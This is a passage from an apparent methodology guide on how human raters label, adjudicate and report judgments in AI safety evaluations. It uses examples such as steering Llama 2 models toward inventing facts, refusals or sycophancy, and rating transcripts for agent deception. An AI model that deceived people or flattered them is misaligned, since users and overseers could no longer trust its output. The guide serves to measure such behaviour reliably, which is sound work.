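| 8 | 69.0% |
| 10 | 70.3% |

One team of eight, with three Asian raters, two White raters and three others, reached 70.1%. More diverse teams were generally more reliable (a correlation of 0.58), which led the researchers to recommend diverse teams of at least eight to ten. But larger teams can also include more groups, so the correlation doesn't separate the benefit of diversity from that of size. It is also unclear exactly how the simulations combined pairwise agreement with the majority vote into one reliability score. Increasing the team from three to ten raters added only 8 points, which is better evidence of diminishing returns than of a minimum team size.

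Adding raters also doesn't make the majority agree with people who apply a different standard. Google's safety experts disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of the DICES conversations. In 30% of the conversations, the experts chose unsafe and the crowd chose safe, and in 4% it was the reverse. The experts may have applied company policy more strictly or noticed harms that the crowd missed. One expert labelled each conversation first and a pool of five then verified that label, so the labels aren't six independent opinions.

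## Settling disagreements and reporting the result

Independent raters often disagree on some items in safety work, so evaluators need adjudication, a procedure that turns conflicting labels into a final one. When Oesterling and colleagues had pairs of language models label the same items from BeaverTails, a safety dataset, the pairs disagreed on 10% to 20% of the items. The researchers expect people to disagree even more.

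### Five ways to settle a split

| Method | What it costs | How bias can return |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | At least three labels for every item | A cue that sways most raters decides the vote |
| Third rater for splits only | One extra label per split | The third rater sees the earlier labels and follows the more persuasive one |
| Discussion to consensus | Several people's time at once | The most confident or senior person decides for the group |
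| Expert adjudicator | A specialist's fee | One person's hopes or views affect every split |
| Keeping all the labels | Several labels per item and a less simple result | The distribution depends on whom the evaluator recruited |

Medical researchers have compared several of these methods, because clinical trials often need experts to decide whether a patient had an event such as a heart attack. *A comparison of approaches for adjudicating outcomes in clinical trials* (Kahan, Feagan and Jairath, 2017) calculates that if three assessors each independently report a false event 10% of the time, a majority vote is wrong only 2.8% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the vote is still wrong 10% of the time. The paper concludes that using more than three assessors is rarely worth the money, because assessors' judgments in real trials tend to be fairly similar.

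Discussion can correct simple oversights, since a rater who missed a command in a transcript will usually concede once someone points it out. But it can make raters' errors less independent. Suppose three raters are each wrong on 20% of items. If they vote separately and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on 10.4%. If two of them always defer to the third, the group is wrong on 20%, or on 30% if the third is a weaker rater with that error rate. Kahan and his co-authors therefore recommend discussion only where it is likely to make the judgments more accurate.

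Evaluators can combine methods to save an expert's time. In *SafeTutors* (2026), a safety test for AI tutors, three raters labelled each item in one stage and the majority decided. All three chose different labels on only 152 of 3,600 items (4.2%), which went to a senior researcher. In two other stages, pairs of raters discussed their disagreements first, and the senior researcher decided only if they couldn't agree. Discussion takes up little of the senior researcher's time, but a rater who knows that researcher's views may give in to them before the researcher sees the item.

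An expert's ruling also depends on the kind of expert. Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, had medical experts and professional fact-checkers review the same 834 passages from chatbots' answers to medical questions. Earlier raters had disagreed with one another or with GPT-5 on most of these passages. The medical experts found factual errors in 692 passages, and the fact-checkers in 596.

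These adjudicators also read comments from the earlier raters and GPT-5 explaining the suspected errors. The medical experts recorded a judgment before reading the comments and could then revise it. They saw an error in 65% of cases before reading them and in 85% after. Many of the comments were probably right, and in more than half of the changed cases the expert had initially asked for more research. But Cecil and Freedman acknowledge that a persuasive comment could mislead an adjudicator. They could measure the comments' effect only because the experts had first judged each case without them.

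### A blinded adjudication, step by step

A study from August 2026 shows how a small team can adjudicate carefully. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, examined a technique that changes a language model's behaviour by adding a calculated pattern of numbers to its internal state. In one part of the study, they tested whether published patterns made two Llama 2 models invent facts, refuse requests or put agreeing with the user ahead of the truth. Three automated graders scored 918 responses from 0 to 10, and the researchers used human ratings to check the graders:

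1. The researchers randomly selected 10 questions for each of the three behaviours. Both models had answered each question at three steering strengths, which gave 180 responses.
2. They recruited two native English speakers from the university community who had taken no part in the experiments or the automated grading.
3. Each rater scored the responses alone and in a different order, using the same scale as the graders. The raters didn't see the model's name, the steering strength or the automated scores.
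4. The raters also recorded an evidence span for each response, which is the passage that supports the score.
5. On 17 responses, the two scores differed by at least three points. One of the study's authors adjudicated these without seeing the model, the steering strength or the automated scores.
6. The author's score became final for those 17 responses. For the other 163, the researchers averaged the two raters' scores.

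The two raters were within one point of each other on 82.2% of responses, with a weighted kappa of 0.920. The automated graders' combined score was within one point of the final human score on 81.7%, with a weighted kappa of 0.929. Agreement was lower for refusals, at 0.863.

The evidence spans can show an adjudicator whether two raters relied on different passages or read the same passage differently. But the adjudicator presumably knew what the team expected to find, which could bias the decision. Strong steering can also make a model's writing odd, so an author who has read many steered responses may recognise them without a label.

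Even if the author had moved all 17 scores by three points in the same direction, the average human score would have changed by less than 0.3 points, and the study's main estimates come from the automated graders. But the human scores are the evidence that those graders work, and an author who can guess a grader's score might unintentionally make the grader look more accurate. An outside adjudicator who didn't know the hypothesis would have removed that doubt, and would have had to read only 17 responses.

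The procedure also included no second check of the 163 responses where the raters' scores were close. If both raters misread a response in the same way, their mistake stayed in the final score.

### Errors that never reach the adjudicator

Suppose two raters each label the same 1,000 items yes or no, and each gets 10% wrong. An adjudicator reviews only the items they disagree on and gets 90% of those right. The table compares independent errors with errors caused by one cue that misleads both raters on the same 100 items.

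| | Independent errors | One cue misleads both raters |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters right | 810 | 900 |
| Raters split | 180 | 0 |
| Both raters wrong | 10 | 100 |
| Splits the adjudicator gets wrong | 18 | 0 |
| Errors in the final labels | 28 | 100 |

Adjudication works well when errors are independent. The final error rate is 2.8%, the same as for a majority vote of three, because a third opinion matters only when the first two differ. The adjudicator reads only 180 items instead of all 1,000.

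When the same cue misleads both raters, they agree perfectly, so the adjudicator has no disagreements to settle and all 100 errors remain. The evaluator therefore also has to check a random sample of the agreed items. In this example, a sample of 50 would contain about five errors, and almost certainly at least one. If a reliable checker finds no errors in 50 agreed items, the evaluator can be about 95% confident that fewer than 6% of the agreed labels are wrong.

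The check works only if the cue doesn't mislead the checker too, so the checker shouldn't see the model's name if the raters did. It also helps to mix items the raters agreed on with items they disagreed on, so that the checker can't tell which labels two raters already chose. An evaluator who finds five errors in the sample should identify the cue, remove it and have new raters label everything again, because correcting only those five would leave about 95 others.

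Cecil and Freedman found many such hidden errors. Their first raters were medical professionals, medical students and AI researchers. At least two of them checked each of 1,741 passages. They agreed on 1,339 passages, but agreed that there was an error in only six of those. GPT-5 flagged hundreds of passages that the raters had accepted. Judged by the raters' agreed labels, only 2% of GPT-5's flags were correct. After the medical experts had adjudicated, the figure was 90%, so an evaluator who trusted the raters' agreement would have rejected a useful detector.

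The cause here was probably inattention rather than a misleading cue, since one false phrase is easy to miss in a long, mostly correct answer. Rechecking agreed items chosen by a model finds more errors per hour than rechecking a random sample. But it can't show how many errors both the raters and the model missed, and it favours the model that chose the items. When Cecil and Freedman ran GPT-5 again, 82% of its flags matched the medical experts' labels, perhaps partly because nobody had adjudicated the new ones. An evaluator can use a model to look for errors and a random sample to estimate how many remain.

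### Why rechecking only the disagreements flatters a grader

Evaluators often recheck reference labels only where an automated grader's labels differ from them. Suppose a grader matches the reference labels on 900 of 1,000 items, and the evaluator settles the other 100 by tossing a coin. About 50 of the tosses will favor the grader, raising its measured accuracy from 90% to about 95%, even though the tosses provide no information about the items. The measured accuracy can't fall, because the evaluator never rechecks the 900 matches.

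Researchers who evaluate medical tests have long known about this problem. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of statistical methods, reports that experts typically advise against the practice because it produces biased estimates. The US FDA's 2007 *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* also highlights its problems.

It has nevertheless reappeared in AI research. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash could find unsupported claims in summaries of news articles. Two of the authors reviewed summaries on which the models and the original label didn't all agree, and they could see the original label and the models' reasons as they did. When the two couldn't agree, a vote among five labels decided, and two of those labels came from the models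 being tested.

On one dataset, the new labels raised Gemini's accuracy from 87.7% to 96.2%. Some of the original labels may well have been wrong, but this design can't show how many. The models' explanations could have swayed the adjudicators, and the researchers assumed that an original label was correct whenever both models agreed with it.

*Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel*, a laboratory study of a test for respiratory infections, handled the same situation better. The new test and an established one gave conflicting results in 86 cases. A third test agreed with the new one in 55 cases and the established one in 31. The researchers published these numbers but didn't reclassify any result, because they had used the third test only on conflicting samples and it could be wrong too.

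When an expert reviews only suspected failures, any failures the first rater missed stay mislabeled. Suppose the first rater misses 10% of deceptive transcripts and wrongly flags 10% of honest ones, and the expert makes each kind of mistake 5% of the time on the flagged transcripts. If their errors are independent, 14.5% of deceptive transcripts end up with the wrong label, compared with 0.5% of honest ones. This method may suit a team that mainly wants to avoid false accusations, but Kahan and his co-authors generally advise against it for comparing two groups. If an expert can't read everything, they suggest that the first rater send the expert every case except those that are clearly not events (here, failures).

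### Whether adjudication changes the result

Adjudication often makes less difference than one might expect from its cost. Cochrane's *Comparison of central adjudication of outcomes and onsite outcome assessment* (2016), by Ndounga Diakou, Trinquart and colleagues, pooled 47 clinical trials with 275,078 patients. In each trial, hospital staff and a central committee both judged the same kind of subjective outcome. On average, the two sets of judgments gave the same estimate of how well the treatment worked (ratio 1.00, 95% confidence interval 0.97 to 1.04).

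In 35 of these trials, the hospital staff didn't know which treatment patients had received, so there was less bias for a committee to correct. The results varied more when the staff did know:

| How the committee worked | Trials | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Blinded staff made the first assessment | 35 | 1.00 (0.96 to 1.04) |
| Staff were unblinded, and the committee reviewed events found independently of them | 2 | 0.76 (0.48 to 1.12) |
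| Staff were unblinded, and the committee reviewed only the events they had found | 10 | 1.11 (0.96 to 1.27) |

A ratio below 1 means the hospital staff reported a larger benefit than the committee did. The pattern fits the idea that a committee can correct biased staff only if it can see the events they overlooked. The three groups differed by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.03), but two trials are far too few to settle the question.

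Research on strokes has found similar results. Godolphin, Bath and Montgomery (2022), in *Should we adjudicate outcomes in stroke trials?*, reviewed 12 studies of adjudication and found no trial whose result would have changed without it. Adjudication cost about £2,700 to £136,000 per trial, and an average of £2,295 per corrected outcome. But in simulations, differential error in only about 2% to 6% of patients was enough to change a trial's result. Random error had to be much more common, affecting 65% of events in one simulated trial.

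For AI evaluators, this suggests blinding the first raters before spending money on adjudicating their labels. Adjudication may still often be worthwhile in AI safety, where some judgments are less clear-cut than whether someone had a stroke. Hospital staff and committees agreed on strokes about 90% of the time, but they agreed only 54% of the time on how likely it was that a treatment had caused a serious adverse event. Deciding whether an agent meant to deceive someone is probably closer to that second task.

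The trials also compared two groups, which largely cancels errors that affect both equally. Adjudication is therefore more useful when an evaluator reports a single model's deception rate, especially if the rubric leaves a lot to the raters' judgment.

### When both readings are reasonable

Some disagreements remain because the rubric can be read two ways or the record doesn't contain enough information to settle the question. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (2023), a survey of research on online toxicity, divides the usual responses into those that try to eliminate disagreement and those that treat it as useful information. The right choice depends on why the raters disagreed, which can be hard to establish.

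*Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) describes an attempt to rule out unclear instructions. The researchers tried their guidelines on about 50 items, revised them, and then had five people label each item separately. All five chose different labels on only about 1% of items, which the researchers took as evidence that the guidelines were clear. This is weak evidence, because five people choosing at random among five labels would all differ less than 4% of the time, and a rule with two plausible meanings would usually split raters three to two. Asking raters which sentence of the rubric they relied on would be a better test.

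The main argument for keeping reasonable disagreements is that a majority vote can hide them completely. Suppose five raters read 100 transcripts. In 40 of them, two of the five raters see deception, and in the other 60, none do. The majority label is "honest" every time, so the reported deception rate is 0%, although 16% of the individual labels are "deceptive". *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), which proposes a method for testing how models interpret instructions, warns that voting can erase such systematic differences.

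However, a company deciding whether to release a model needs a yes-or-no answer. If its policy forbids release above a deception rate of 5%, someone has to decide whether those 40 transcripts count toward that rate. Publishing the distribution without a rule for counting them leaves that decision to executives who have already seen the result and may want to release the model.

Evaluators can meet both needs by keeping every label and choosing the rule for the release decision in advance. A company that considers a missed deception much worse than a false alarm might count any transcript that at least two of five raters call deceptive. The rate in the example would then be 40%. This rule reflects how much risk the company accepts and doesn't establish that the model deceived anyone in those transcripts. *Adversarial Pragmatics* also separates labeling from the final decision. Raters record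 their labels without having to agree, and the team later decides on the benchmark label and records how it did so.

Raters can also deliberate, either to improve the definitions or to reconsider their labels. *Annotator in the Loop* (Schmer-Galunder, Wheelock and colleagues, 2024) describes two groups of four people hired to label online comments for qualities such as respect, curiosity and moral outrage. In three 90-minute training sessions, the members of each group labelled examples alone, discussed their disagreements and helped improve the definitions. The researchers then froze the definitions but held weekly meetings about difficult examples.

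They report better agreement than with traditional methods, and argue that raters who work alone miss what others with different experiences notice. But their raters also had interviews, training and regular feedback, so the improvement may not have come from deliberation. The weekly meetings could also have taught each group unwritten rules. The method costs at least $2,550 per rater, since each worked 17 hours a week for 10 weeks at $15 an hour or more.

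*Judgment Sieve* (2023), a study of uncertainty in group judgments, notes that how well deliberation works depends on the task, who is in the group, and whether participants have learned to argue effectively and collaboratively.

A safer design would have raters lock their own labels, exchange written reasons anonymously, and then label the item again in private. This makes it harder for a senior or confident rater to dominate. The reasons for changing a label matter here, as they do when raters revise labels after learning an outcome. If several people change their labels and nobody has pointed to an overlooked fact, the evaluator should suspect social pressure and give more weight to the original labels.

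### What to put in the report

Readers can check for most of the biases described so far only if the evaluator publishes more than the final labels. The report on the web-shop evaluation might contain the following.

| Information | Example |
|---|---|
| Original labels | Every rater's label for every transcript, under a permanent code, including "unresolved" and "abstain" |
| Who knew what, and when | Raters didn't know the model or the hypothesis, and saw the agent's reasoning only after labelling its report for accuracy |
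| Expertise and relevant leanings | All six raters passed the test on software transcripts, and none works for the developer |
| Changes made in adjudication | For each model, how many labels changed to "deceptive", how many changed to "honest", and why |
| Checks on agreed labels | How many agreed transcripts the checker read, and how many labels were wrong |
| Result under each settlement rule | The deception rate by majority vote, by adjudication and by the other rules |

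The relevant leanings depend on what raters are judging. Their party loyalties matter when they judge political slant, but for most coding transcripts it is more useful to know whether they have a financial interest in the model. Readers might identify individuals in a small panel from these details, so it is safer to publish totals for the whole panel. *Adversarial Pragmatics* plans to store raters' identities, qualifications and conflicts of interest separately from their labels.

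*AURA-Eval* (2026), which tests whether AI agents recognise risks and act safely, is a good model for reporting adjudication. Three people labelled each item without seeing any automated labels. They agreed unanimously on 165 items and by majority on 67, and each chose a different label on 11. Reviewers then settled the unresolved cases, and the researchers stored the final labels separately, leaving the original ones unchanged. The researchers also disclosed that they had dropped 8 of the 251 items. Without this disclosure, a team could raise its agreement rate by discarding difficult cases.

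Evaluators should report both the number and direction of the changes for each model. Changes that cancel out leave the gap between two models unchanged, but in the earlier example of the unblinded rater, 12 changes in the expected direction widened the gap from 10 to 16 percentage points.

The rule for settling disagreements can also reverse a result. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), which tests a method for making modified language models safer, uses the majority label of several automated graders. When the researchers scored the same responses with one grader at a time, the method's estimated effect on safety sometimes switched between positive and negative, especially for small models.

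The same thing can happen with people. Suppose three raters label 200 transcripts from a new model and 200 from an old one.

| Raters who say "deceptive" | New model | Old model |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 10 | 16 |
| Two | 10 | 14 |
| One | 40 | 10 |
| None | 140 | 160 |

An adjudicator then reviews every case on which the raters split, and labels 16 of the new model's 50 and 12 of the old model's 24 "deceptive".

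| Settlement rule | New model | Old model |
|---|---|---|
| All three raters must say "deceptive" | 5% | 8% |
| Majority vote | 10% | 15% |
| Adjudicator decides the splits | 13% | 14% |
| Average share of "deceptive" labels | 15% | 14% |
| One rater is enough | 30% | 20% |

The new model looks a third less deceptive than the old one by majority vote, but 50% more deceptive if one rater's suspicion is enough. The frozen analysis plan determines which figure is the main result, but the full table shows that the comparison depends mainly on 40 transcripts in which only one rater saw deception. Those transcripts need rereading before anyone claims that the new model is more honest.
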